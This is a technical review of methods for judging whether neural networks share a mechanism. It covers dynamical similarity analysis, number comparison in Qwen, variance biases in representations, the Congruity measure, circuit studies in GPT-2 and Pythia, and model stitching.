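Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) argue in *Beyond DSA* that DSA does not test for conjugacy, because conjugate systems can fail to match under every rotation and non-conjugate systems can match perfectly.

A pair of matrices illustrates the missed match:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad A'=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&-0.4\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The second system is the first written in slanted coordinates, so the two are conjugate. Even so, the DSA distance between their matrices is 0.31, slightly more than the 0.30 between *A* and a truly different system, which keeps 0.2 of its second coordinate at each step instead of 0.5. In practice, the rescaling in the second step of DSA removes a purely linear slant if both recordings cover corresponding paths and the reduction drops nothing. The rescaling cannot in general remove a nonlinear relabelling, and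 the reduction may keep different directions in each system.

Godara and colleagues tested such relabellings with delay embeddings, DSA's usual setting. They took a system whose state moves a fixed fraction of the way towards a resting point at every step, and relabelled its states with a wavy function. A measure of conjugacy should stay at zero under this relabelling, but the DSA distance, after adjustment for rank, rose to between 0.5 and 0.8 as the waves became stronger. That distance is an average over conjugate pairs only, so it doesn't show whether DSA would still rank those pairs as closer than non-conjugate ones.

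The researchers also ran a test that does bear on ranking, using ten versions of the logistic map, $f(x)=kx(1-x)$, whose behaviour ranges from settling at one point to chaos as *k* increases. They calculated the DSA distance between every pair, then relabelled the states of one system in each pair and recalculated the distances. Under the strongest relabellings, the correlation between the old and new distances fell below 0.5. They used a fixed set of wave functions as measurements instead of delays, so the result applies more to DSA's method of comparing matrices than to its usual procedure.

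Godara and colleagues use infinite random sequences to show the opposite failure. One system contains all sequences of two symbols, as from tossing a coin, and the other contains all sequences of three symbols. In both, each step shifts the sequence by one place. The systems are not conjugate, because a relabelling would have to match up their fixed points. These are the constant sequences, and the first system has two while the second has three. Yet their exact Koopman operators are equivalent under the infinite-dimensional counterpart of a rotation. The linear description does not preserve the information about which states the measurements came from.

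Their alternative, conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA), starts with a family of candidate relabellings. For each one, it calculates how the measurements would change and checks how well that change aligns the two fitted matrices. In the test with wavy relabellings, the CSA distance never exceeded about 0.08, but the researchers had given CSA a family that contained the correct relabelling and had not given DSA this information. With two trained networks, nobody knows in advance which family to search. Godara and colleagues present CSA as a way to isolate the mathematical problem and acknowledge that it isn't yet automated.

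The critique also changes how to interpret a fastDSA result. Behrad and colleagues compared fastDSA with a faster method that uses only eigenvalues. They built two systems with the same eigenvalues but different eigenvectors, and counted it as a success that fastDSA distinguished them. But the matrices *A* and *A*′ also have the same eigenvalues and different eigenvectors, and they describe one system in two sets of coordinates. Whether the two systems Behrad and colleagues built really differ must therefore depend on their nonlinear terms. Sensitivity to eigenvectors may be useful for some purposes, but it is a fault in a test of conjugacy.

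### Whether shared dynamics is a shared mechanism

Exact conjugacy between two networks would be strong evidence of a shared mechanism if it also covered how inputs affect the state and how the state determines the output. Every intervention on one network's state would then have a counterpart in the other with the same effect on all later outputs.

The conditions about input and output matter because networks with the same graph of fixed points can compute different functions. Reversing the input weight of the one-bit memory, from 3 to −3, makes it store the opposite of each pulse, but its fixed points and its behaviour between pulses do not change. Reversing the readout as well restores the original function.

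Conjugacy is also too strict to apply to whole networks. The full state spaces of a network with 64 neurons and one with 256 have different dimensions, so no continuous, reversible relabelling exists between them. Researchers must restrict the comparison to the states that the networks actually visit, or to a few directions within that set, and two networks may match under one restriction but not another. The relabelling also ignores which neuron does what. Bertram and colleagues found that dynamical similarity did not reflect the changes in neuronal organisation that they had trained into their image classifiers.

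In practice, DSA compares matrices fitted to recorded activity, which does not establish conjugacy. Like RSA and CKA, it has the weakness of including activity that the network never uses. Suppose a network stores a number along one direction, with an eigenvalue of 1, while noise in two other directions vanishes after one step. A second network is identical except that activity in those two directions rotates by 30 degrees per step, without affecting the output. The DSA distance between their matrices is 1.41. If the first network instead lost its memory, so that all activity vanished after one step, the distance between its original and changed matrices would be only 1. InputDSA would leave out the rotation if no input could set it off, but would include it if an input could, even though the rotation does not affect the output.

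## Number comparison in language models: structure that is present but not used

The idle neurons in the opening examples were built by hand. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar situation in a trained language model. The model arranges numbers along a curve but compares two numbers using their positions along a single straight direction.

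Researchers call such a curve, or a curved surface, a manifold. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled it in three language models as a helix, which combines a straight line with several circles:

$$h(a)=C\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\Big]^{\top}$$

Here $h(a)$ is the activation vector for the number $a$, $C$ is a fitted matrix, and the periods $T$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The numbers 17 and 27 have the same last digit, so they are at the same point on the circle of period 10, but they are at different points on the line. The line would be enough to compare two numbers by size.

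### How Qwen compares two numbers

Hindupur and colleagues studied one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It reads numbers digit by digit and keeps a vector of 3,584 activations for each token, which its 28 layers update in turn. The researchers gave the model one worked example, then asked it for the larger of two two-digit numbers. It answered correctly for every possible pair.

They then used interchange interventions. In one case, the source prompt contained 99 and 61, and the base prompt contained 12 and 61. They copied part of the activation for 99 into the base prompt's run, at the position of 12. When the swap succeeds, the model answers 12, because it computes that the first position holds the larger number and then outputs the number at that position in the base prompt.

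Distributed alignment search, the method that learns which direction to swap, found a direction *u* in layer 13 along which the activation rises with the first number. The researchers fitted it on 128 examples and tested it on 400 others, where swapping *u* alone changed the answer as predicted 94 per cent of the time. From this and later interventions they infer the following algorithm:

1. The model stores the size of the first number along *u*.
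2. An attention head in layer 14 copies that size to the position of the second number and adds it along a new direction, $v_1$.
3. The size of the second number already lies along another direction there, $v_2$, so each pair of numbers becomes a point on a plane:

$$x=v_1f_1(y_1)+v_2f_2(y_2)$$

4. Neurons in layer 14 respond to limited regions of this plane, and some of them compare the two numbers within a region. Neurons in layer 15 combine these local results into a comparison that holds for all pairs.
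5. A single direction in layer 15 records which position holds the larger number.

The functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ need not be linear. The cosine between $v_1$ and $v_2$ is only −0.08, so the two sizes barely interfere. The table gives the percentage of swaps that produced the predicted first digit:

| Activations swapped | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| Direction *u*, at the first number | 94.0 | not tested |
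| All of layer 13, at the first number | 7.2 | not tested |
| Direction $v_2$, at the second number | 0.0 | 79.0 |
| Plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$, at the second number | 81.0 | 94.8 |
| All of layer 14, at the second number | 82.5 | 98.5 |

The last two rows give the strongest evidence for the algorithm, since swapping two dimensions works almost as well as swapping all 3,584. Twelve neurons, six in each of layers 14 and 15, account for much of the effect. Holding these neurons at their original values made swapping the plane significantly less effective.

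The result for all of layer 13 is harder to explain. That swap includes the same change along *u*, so its other changes must cancel the effect. Swapping *u* alone also creates a state that no prompt produces, which combines the size of 99 with every other property of 12. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that their search can find such shortcuts. The evidence for $v_2$ doesn't have this weakness, because $v_2$ is the top principal component, which they found without using the model's answers.

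Variance is sometimes a good guide to which direction the comparison uses. At the second number, the comparison uses the direction of greatest variance. At the first, the principal components had too little effect on the answer, so the researchers had to search for the direction.

The study does not show that the curve is irrelevant to comparison. The interventions show that changing a few directions is enough to change the answer, but Hindupur and colleagues do not claim that those directions are necessary. They also used numbers at least ten apart, with different first digits. Comparing 47 with 43 requires the last digit, which the circle of period 10 encodes, so the circles might matter for close pairs. A test with three numbers gave similar results, but the swaps rarely changed the answer itself, so the researchers measured shifts in the model's scores for the possible answers.

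Some computations do use curved structure. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that transforms a curved representation of character counts to determine where to break a line. Hindupur and colleagues contrast their own result with this one.

### The same curve with a different comparison

If a comparison uses one direction of a curve, two networks can match on almost the whole curve and differ in that direction. They can also agree in that direction while the rest of their geometry differs. An invented example with the numbers 1 to 4 shows both cases. It uses three features, each with a mean of zero and uncorrelated with the others:

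| Number | Size | Bend | Place in the German dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (eins) | −3 | 6 | −1 |
| 2 (zwei) | −1 | −6 | 3 |
| 3 (drei) | 1 | −6 | −3 |
| 4 (vier) | 3 | 6 | 1 |

A sizing network stores each number's size and a second value, the bend, which together place its four activation vectors on a U-shaped curve. Given two numbers, it outputs the larger one. A dictionary network stores the alphabetical position of each number's German name, along with a bend, and outputs the number whose name comes later. Neither network uses the bend to choose its answer, so swapping bend values between inputs doesn't change either network's answers.

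The squared entries sum to 20 for size, 20 for dictionary place and 144 for bend. The two networks share only the bend, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{144^2}{20^2+144^2}\approx0.98$$

Without the bend, CKA is 0. Linear regression from the dictionary network explains 88 per cent of the variance in the sizing network but recovers nothing about size.

The bend can also hide a shared comparison, as an idle neuron did in the opening examples. A third network that stores only size compares numbers exactly as the sizing network does, but its CKA with the sizing network is

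$$\frac{20^2}{\sqrt{20^2+144^2}\times20}\approx0.14$$

and removing the bend raises it to 1. Correlated features in image stimuli can also produce a misleading match, but the sizing and dictionary networks share a feature exactly, and the problem is that neither uses it.

### Variance explained and causal role

The example separates the variance a feature explains from its causal role, which similarity scores tend to merge. The variance explained is the share of a layer's variation that a regression can predict from the feature's value. The causal role is the effect on the output when an experimenter changes the feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites a case from human vision, in which researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

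In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested whether the two quantities agree when a network uses all the features in question. They trained networks to report several independent features through separate outputs. In the simplest experiment, a four-layer network received 32 binary inputs. The easy task was to report the value of one input, and the hard task was to report whether the sum of four others was odd. The network performed both tasks perfectly on training inputs and new ones.

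A linear readout turns each feature in the last hidden layer into one binary answer, so the features have the same remaining role there. But according to the summary in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the layer's variance and the hard feature only about 5 per cent.

The 2024 study checked that both features affect the output. For each feature, the researchers calculated the difference between the typical activations with and without it, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. They could reverse every answer about either feature without changing any answer about the other, unless the change to the activations was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller change, as expected from its lower variance.

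Simplifying the activations removes the hard feature first. With only the top two principal components, the network still reported the easy feature perfectly, but it reported the hard feature at chance level until the researchers kept at least four components. In a plot of the top two components, the activations form two clean clusters, so the network appears to do only the easy task.

Lampinen and colleagues trace the imbalance to two causes. First, networks usually learn simple features before hard ones, and training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Second, a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that are not linearly equivalent, as the two families of XOR solutions illustrate. A regression on only the final odd-or-even value misses variation from the intermediate steps. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern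 of its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

Other details of training had similar effects. Features present in only 10 per cent of examples explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them. In transformers that output several features in sequence, earlier features generally explained more. The direction of the bias varied. Ordinary convolutional networks represented an object's colour most strongly, while ResNets, which have connections that skip layers, represented shape most strongly even though they learned it more slowly. Dropout, which randomly silences neurons during training, could slightly reverse the easy feature's advantage when combined with the Adam optimiser. A researcher therefore cannot correct a similarity score with one standard adjustment for difficulty.

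### What this does to RSA and regression

CKA squares variances, so if an easy feature accounts for 50 per cent of the variance along one direction and a hard feature accounts for 5 per cent along another, agreement on the easy feature counts a hundred times as much. RSA with Euclidean distances also gives more weight to high-variance features.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found this effect with RSA before the variance measurements were made. A network trained on both an easy and a hard task looked much like one trained only on the easy task. Similarity between two networks trained on the same task also depended on the task. In image classifiers, the average RSA score was 0.62 between two networks trained to recognise shape, but 0.41 between two trained on texture, the harder task. Two untrained networks scored 0.62, so two networks trained on the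 same task can be less similar than two untrained ones.

The later experiments produced a stronger reversal. Networks trained on a pair of hard features were sometimes more similar to networks trained on easy features of the same inputs than to other networks trained on the same hard pair. Cosine and Euclidean distances gave qualitatively similar results.

Regression has the same problem when researchers judge it by total variance explained. A network that computes only the easy feature could explain about half the variance in a network that computes both, and would gain only about five percentage points by also learning the hard one. Neuroscientists often judge a model against a noise ceiling, which is how well one person's or animal's brain activity predicts another's. If two brains represent a difficult feature in incompatible ways, neither will predict the other's version of it, so a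 model could reach the ceiling without computing that feature. Lampinen and colleagues raise the open question of whether brains have the same biases, but do not claim to answer it.

They also grant that the easy feature affects behaviour, and that the network trained on both tasks resembles the easy-task network because the two share part of their computation. Strongly represented features also influence later learning. When the researchers trained new classifiers on the hidden layer, using labels that both features predicted equally well, the classifiers relied more on the easy feature once the features were highly predictive. The 2025 paper concludes that representational analysis can identify some of what a system computes but may not give a complete account.

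A new similarity score would not easily remove this limit. Giving every direction equal weight would mostly amplify noise, because at most two dimensions of the last hidden layer affect the two outputs. Interventions provide better evidence, but researchers usually intervene on features they have already found with regression or principal components. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from behaviour and accounting for all of it. In their small network, an experimenter who had found only the easy feature could remove it, see that the odd-or-even answers were still correct, and conclude that they had missed something.

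### Structure that another task may use

One objection to discounting structure that is unused in one task is that the network may use it in another. Hindupur and colleagues limit their claim to comparison and suggest that addition may depend on more of the curve. If so, the circles would be part of the mechanism for addition but not for comparison.

Kantamneni and Tegmark provide evidence that GPT-J uses a helix, made up of circles and a line, to add numbers. Replacing a number's activations with values calculated from the fitted helix raised the logit of the correct sum by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations. The circles alone gave 6.83, and a polynomial curve with the same number of terms gave only 3.09. Removing the helix from the activations harmed addition about as much as removing the activations entirely. For integer division by five, however, the helix and the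 polynomial were equally effective, at 4.55, so the usefulness of the circles depends on the task.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that different tasks can share circular features in Llama. They located these features with probes trained on addition problems. Changing the features altered the model's answers about weekdays and months, even though the probes had not been trained on either.

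None of these experiments used Qwen, so they don't establish that a single network uses its circles for addition but not for comparison. They do support measuring causal role separately for each task. A score over the whole curve may be appropriate for studying what two networks could do with numbers in general, but it is a poor test of whether they compare numbers in the same way.

Structure can also appear without being usable in any obvious way. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained several types of language model on the same text and looked for repeating patterns in their number embeddings. An LSTM's embeddings had a stronger pattern of period 10 than a transformer's. But on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a linear classifier scored 85 at reading a number's last digit from the transformer's embeddings and no better than chance from the LSTM's.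 The LSTM's average embeddings for different last digits were far apart, but the embeddings of numbers that shared a last digit varied so much that the groups overlapped.

The frequencies of numbers in ordinary text themselves have the same repeating pattern. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random draw from those frequencies, a transformer still developed the pattern, but a number's last digit could no longer be read from its representations. Two networks can therefore acquire matching periodic structure from the statistics of their training data, whether or not either network uses it. Even the transformer's high score doesn't establish that it uses the last digit in a computation.

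## Transformers built to run known algorithms

With trained networks such as Qwen, researchers had to work out the mechanism before they could judge a similarity score against it. Sun and Toneva instead wrote six algorithms for one task, built hundreds of transformers that run them, and tested whether similarity scores could separate networks with different algorithms. The scores separated them well enough to make this the strongest evidence that representational similarity can reveal a shared algorithm. The method compares each network with altered versions of itself as well as with the other network. An earlier experiment illustrates why a score for a single pair is hard to interpret.

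### Bracket matching in small transformers

In *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers to predict which type of bracket would close next in text with 20 bracket types, nested up to ten deep. After "[ ] ( [ ]", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is ")". Other researchers had already designed a two-layer transformer for this task. Its first layer calculates the nesting depth at each position, and its second layer finds the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. From plots of the activations, Friedman and colleagues judged that their trained networks worked in much the same way.

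In one study, researchers trained three networks from different random weights at each of five widths, from 16 to 256. They used CKA to measure how similar the second layer's keys and queries, the vectors that determine which earlier position the layer reads from, were between networks of equal width. They also counted how often two networks predicted the same closing bracket. As width increased, the keys and queries became more similar, but the networks' predictions agreed less often on sentences unlike those in training, such as more deeply nested ones.

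The result also depended on which component the researchers compared. On the deeply nested sentences, similarity at the output of the second layer's MLP tracked agreement between predictions more closely than similarity at the keys and queries did.

Three networks give only three pairs at each width, and the experiment compared scores with behaviour, not with mechanism. The networks may all match brackets by depth and differ only in how well this works at depths absent from training. A high CKA would then correctly reflect a shared algorithm but be a poor guide to whether the networks' predictions agree. The scores alone cannot show whether this is the case, because CKA has no built-in threshold for a match.

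### Six algorithms for one task

Sun and Toneva's task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers, each between 1 and 10, is a permutation, meaning that it contains every number exactly once. Four of their algorithms sort the list first. The other two, which they call counting-based, look for repeated numbers, since a list of ten that misses a number must repeat another. A list of three shows the steps:

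| Algorithm | Steps | Result for 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (sorting) | Sort, subtract neighbours, check that the differences are equal | 1, 1 |
| 2 (sorting) | Sort in descending order, add each entry's index, check that the results are equal | 3, 3, 3 |
| 3 (sorting) | Sort, pair the list with its reverse, add each pair, check that the sums are equal | 4, 4, 4 |
| 4 (sorting) | Sort, check that odd and even numbers alternate | odd, even, odd |
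| 5 (counting) | Check whether any two entries are equal, add neighbouring results, check that the sums are equal | no repeats |
| 6 (counting) | Replace each entry with the number of smaller entries, check for repeats | 2, 0, 1 |

As described, the algorithms do not compute exactly the same function. The third also accepts 1, 2, 2, 3, because each pair in that list adds up to 4, and the first accepts a list of one repeated number.

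Sun and Toneva wrote each algorithm in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and compiled it into a transformer's weights. Compiled transformers are much tidier than trained ones, so Sun and Toneva used each as a template for training 100 others, with a method from *InterpBench* (Gupta et al., 2024). Each new network starts from random weights and learns to respond to interchange interventions as the template does. It also learns to keep its output unchanged when a component with no counterpart in the algorithm is swapped, which discourages it from computing the answer by another route.

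The resulting 600 networks had two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048. All were at least 96 per cent accurate. That accuracy is hard to interpret because only about one random list in 2,756 is a permutation, and Sun and Toneva do not say what proportion of their test lists were permutations.

### The Congruity procedure

Most networks contain components that do not affect the behaviour under study. Altering these components changes the activations but not the mechanism, so each alteration produces another implementation of the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva's measure, Congruity, uses such variants as a yardstick:

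1. Make two variants of each network.
2. Run all four variants on the same inputs and record their hidden activations.
3. Check whether a variant of network 1 is closer to the other variant of network 1 than to a variant of network 2.
4. Make the same check starting from a variant of network 2.
5. Repeat with new variants, and calculate the proportion of rounds in which the variant of the same network was closer, $p_1$ for network 1 and $p_2$ for network 2.

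The result is

$$\text{Congruity}=1-|p_1+p_2-1|$$

If the two sets of variants are indistinguishable, a variant of the same network is closer half the time, so both proportions are 0.5 and Congruity is 1. If a variant of the same network is always closer, both proportions are 1 and Congruity is 0. With proportions of 0.95 and 0.97, Congruity is 0.08.

The distance in steps 3 and 4 is the error left by the best linear map from one set of activations to the other. Because linear prediction can succeed in one direction and fail in the other, Sun and Toneva calculate the error both ways and keep the larger one.

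A similarity score for one pair of networks reflects both differences that matter to the mechanism and differences that don't. Suppose two identical comparing networks, like those in the opening examples, each gain an idle neuron. If the two idle neurons hold different values, CKA falls. Now suppose a researcher makes variants of each network by filling its idle neuron with new values, drawn from the same range for both networks. Variants of one network then differ from each other as much as they differ from variants of the other, so Congruity is close to 1.

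In the permutation task, Congruity was high between networks that ran the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms, which means that variants of the same algorithm were closer to each other than to variants of a different one in about 79 per cent of comparisons. It averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, which corresponds to 99.5 per cent of comparisons. The sorting algorithms may be harder to separate because they share their first step and differ only in the check that follows.

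The average of 0.43 covers a four-by-four block of results, which may include the comparisons of each algorithm with itself. If it does, and those four values are near 1, the average between different sorting algorithms is about 0.24, though the gap between sorting and counting would remain large.

The division into sorting and counting is also less clear-cut than the labels suggest. Algorithm 6 counts how many entries are smaller than each entry, which gives that entry's position in the sorted list, but it doesn't rearrange the entries. Grouping the algorithms by whether they rank the entries would put it with the first four.

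These networks were also a favourable test case for the method because all 100 networks for one algorithm learned from the same template, which fixed the intermediate quantities they had to compute. Networks that learn a task without a template may run the same algorithm with more varied intermediate steps.

### Identifying the indirect object

Sun and Toneva then applied Congruity to language models whose circuits other researchers had studied. The models had to complete sentences such as "After Ann and Ben had lunch, Ben gave a book to" with the name that appears only once. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, describe how GPT-2 does this in three steps:

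1. Some attention heads detect that "Ben" appears twice.
2. Inhibition heads send a signal against that name to the end of the sentence.
3. Mover heads, which copy a name into the prediction, therefore turn to "Ann".

Earlier researchers had found this circuit in GPT-2 small, and Merullo and colleagues reproduced it in GPT-2 medium with minor differences. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues studied the same task in Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes, in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). Citing these two studies, Sun and Toneva treat the GPT-2 models as sharing one circuit and the Pythia models as sharing a different one.

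They made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the circuit. For each sentence, the replacements came from running the model on the same sentence with the two names swapped. They then compared the variants' activations on 200 sentences. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families of variants, and 0.13 between them.

The agreement within families is notable because the models range from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. But Tigges and colleagues point out that the Pythia models share their architecture, training setup and training data. High Congruity could therefore reflect this common background rather than a shared circuit. Testing that would require comparing two models from different families that have the same circuit, or two from the same family that have different circuits.

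The circuits of the two families also differ only partly. The Pythia circuit uses the same three steps as the GPT-2 circuit. The clearest difference is in the attention heads that lower the scores of names appearing earlier in the sentence. In GPT-2 small, these heads lower the correct name's score, which harms performance, whereas in Pythia they lower the wrong name's score, which helps. The value of 0.13 is far too low if the algorithm is described only by its three steps, which GPT-2 and Pythia share, but it is reasonable if the description includes the effect of each type of head.

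At that finer level, GPT-2 medium does not closely match GPT-2 small. Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-2 medium's most important head for the task suppresses the repeated name, as the Pythia heads do. Congruity still groups the two GPT-2 models together.

Some pairs from different families also had unexpectedly high values: Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva have no firm explanation but suggest subtle similarities in the mover heads. The head in GPT-2 medium that lowers the wrong name could help explain its match with Pythia-160M, but not the match between Pythia-410M and GPT-2 small.

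A further experiment shows that Congruity values from different settings are hard to compare. Sun and Toneva calculated Congruity in GPT-2 between predicting the next token of ordinary text and naming a word's part of speech. They expected higher Congruity for tokens that depend mainly on grammar, and found it for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation. But Congruity across all tokens was 0.48, higher than the average of 0.43 among algorithms that all sort the same list.

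### The theorems and their assumptions

Sun and Toneva also try to prove that representational similarity is tied to a shared interpretation, their term for an algorithm described at a fixed level of detail. They define the distance between two interpretations, $d_{\text{interp}}$, by comparing the sets of all their implementations. It is the furthest that any implementation in either set lies from the nearest one in the other set. The width of a set, $\kappa$, is the largest distance between two implementations within it. The main assumptions are:

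- The outputs of the two networks differ by at most $\Delta$.
- In network *i*, a linear map that does not stretch the activations can predict the output from any layer, and any layer from the output, with an error of at most $\delta_i$.
- The distance between implementations depends on a fixed set of measurable quantities, which the representations reveal with an error of at most $\omega$.
- A small change to a circuit changes its representations by at most $\Lambda$ times as much.

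If $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the distance between the two networks' representations, the first theorem gives an upper limit:

$$d_{\text{interp}}\le\kappa_1+\kappa_2+2\omega+d_{\text{repr}}+\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta$$

This theorem also requires the second algorithm to have at least one implementation on the first network's architecture that satisfies the linear assumption. Networks with similar representations then have similar interpretations, but only if the widths are small. Even when the representations match perfectly, the distance between the interpretations can be as large as the sum of the two widths. An algorithm with many varied implementations has a large width, so the theorem guarantees little about it.

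The second theorem gives a lower limit, which should show that dissimilar representations imply different interpretations:

$$d_{\text{interp}}\ge\frac{d_{\text{repr}}-(\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta)}{\Lambda+1}$$

However, $d_{\text{repr}}$ is never greater than $\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta$, by a lemma in the same paper. One can predict the first network's output from its layers, use that output in place of the second network's, and predict the second network's layers from it. The three errors add up to at most $\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta$. The numerator is therefore never positive, so the theorem's lower bound on the distance is zero or negative, which is true of any distance. The theorem does not support inferring different algorithms from dissimilar representations.

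The linear assumption causes this problem. If each layer is almost a linear function of the output, networks with matching outputs must have similar layers whatever algorithm they use. The assumption can fail badly when algorithms differ in their intermediate steps. In the Pizza algorithm, for example, the average of the two embeddings has no linear relation to the logits, so $\delta$ would have to be as large as the activations.

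A third theorem concerns Congruity itself. For any small margin $\varepsilon$, it states that

$$p_1\ge1-P(d_{\text{same}}>\kappa_1+\varepsilon)-P(d_{\text{other}}<d_{\text{interp}}-\varepsilon)$$

where $d_{\text{same}}$ is the representational distance between two implementations of the first algorithm, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the distance from one of these to an implementation of the second. The proof works only if the two interpretations are further apart than the first set is wide, a condition that the theorem omits. Without it, the theorem fails when both networks have the same interpretation. Then $d_{\text{interp}}$ is zero and both probabilities can be zero, which would make $p_1$ equal to 1, although by symmetry it should be 0.5. With the condition added, the theorem makes sense: Congruity is low when two sets of implementations are far apart compared with their widths. The case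 for Congruity therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

### The choice of variants

Congruity is meant to compare models without interpreting them, so it would lose much of its appeal if researchers had to find a trained model's circuit before making variants of it. Sun and Toneva argue that the hard part is finding the smallest circuit, which Congruity doesn't require. Researchers only have to identify individual components that are unimportant and can be safely altered, and fast methods exist for scoring them.

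But components that are unimportant individually may matter together. If two attention heads can each perform the other's function, removing either has no effect, but removing both does. Tigges and colleagues suspect that language models compensate in this way, because the heads in a circuit changed during training while performance stayed stable. They counted a circuit as adequate if it recovered 80 per cent of the model's performance, and they note that there is no definitive way to check that a circuit is complete. Researchers can partly guard against this problem by confirming that each variant still gives the original answers.

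The variants may also cover only some of an algorithm's implementations. For example, if two Clock networks for modular addition have no frequencies in common, variants that alter only a network's unused components keep its frequencies. Neither network's circles can be predicted linearly from the other's, so each variant stays closer to the network it came from, and Congruity is close to 0 even though both networks run the Clock. If the variants were instead newly trained Clocks with randomly chosen frequencies, Congruity would be close to 1.

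This matters for the language-model results because the two experiments made variants differently. For the permutation task, Sun and Toneva trained new networks of many shapes, using the known algorithm as a guide. For the language models, they altered unused heads and left the circuit unchanged. The success of the first test therefore does not show that the second method is well calibrated. The value of 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia could mean that the models run different algorithms, or that they run the same algorithm in ways the variants did not cover.

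Altering components too strongly creates the opposite problem. If large random changes dominate the activations, variants of one network differ from each other as much as they differ from any other network, so Congruity rises regardless of which algorithms the networks run.

Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the alterations determine the level of detail at which Congruity compares algorithms. Researchers who use Congruity must therefore decide in advance which differences between networks are irrelevant, although they do not need to write down the algorithm.

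The formula can also give a perfect score to networks that are easy to tell apart. Congruity is 1 when both proportions are 0.5, but also when $p_1$ is 1 and $p_2$ is 0. This could happen if the variants of network 1, represented as points, lie almost on top of one another, while those of network 2 lie at a distance of 1 from them in directions perpendicular to one another. Any two variants of network 2 are then 1.41 apart, so each is closer to network 1 than to the others of its own network. Such an arrangement could arise if one model had many more unused components than the other, as models of different sizes may. Reporting the two proportions separately would reveal the problem, as would replacing the formula with $1-|p_1-0.5|-|p_2-0.5|$, which gives 0 in this case and agrees with Congruity whenever both proportions are at least 0.5.

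## Causal and weight-based tests of a shared mechanism

Congruity, like the scores it builds on, compares recorded activations. An experimenter can instead put activations from one network into another and see whether the second network can use them. This tests causal effects directly, which a similarity score cannot do, but two networks with different mechanisms can still pass the test.

### Model stitching

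Model stitching joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, using a map that converts the first network's activations into a form the second can use. Researchers freeze both networks and train only the map. If the joined network performs well, they often conclude that the two layers connected by the map represent the input in similar ways.

Stitching has one clear advantage over CKA. Idle neurons in either network need not lower the result, because the map can ignore them in the first network and the later layers ignore them in the second. But success can be too easy. The counting network from the opening examples stitches perfectly into the comparing network if the map subtracts twice the second neuron from the first and sends the result to the comparing network's first neuron:

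| Input | Counting network | After the map | Comparing network's own activations | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1, 1 | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The map has already computed the answer, and the comparing network only passes it on. The stitched activations also lose the distinction between (0, 1) and (1, 0), which the comparing network normally makes.

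*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) gives two reasons for such false matches. First, a stitch replaces the whole activation, so it can succeed with one workable activation for each output, without reproducing the natural variation in the receiving network's activations. Second, the stitch can draw on activity that the first network never uses. For example, a network that predicts postage but also stores the colour of the wrapping could be stitched to one that names the colour.

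Grant cites two studies that found problems of this kind. Smith, Mannering and Marcu showed in 2025 that stitched activations can vary along fewer dimensions than the receiving network's own activations do, and that networks trained on notably different tasks can be stitched together successfully. Hernandez and colleagues showed in 2022 that a network's later layers can be stitched into another network however far they are from the receiving layer.

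### How Model Alignment Search works

Model Alignment Search (MAS) transplants only part of an activation and leaves the rest in place. It combines stitching with distributed alignment search, which learns the directions to swap within one network. Each network *i* gets its own matrix $Q_i$, a rotation multiplied by a scale factor, which should gather the information that affects behaviour into the first few coordinates. A transplant from network *j* into network *i* produces the activation

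$$\hat h_i=Q_i^{-1}\big[(I-D_i)\,Q_ih_i+D_j\,Q_jh_j\big]$$

Here $h_i$ is the receiving network's activation and $h_j$ is the donor's. The matrices *D*, which contain only zeros and ones, select the coordinates to transplant. If the layers have different widths, rows of zeros make up the difference.

The experimenter freezes the networks and trains the matrices to minimise

$$\mathcal L=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb E\big[\ell\big(f_i(\hat h_i),\,y\big)\big]$$

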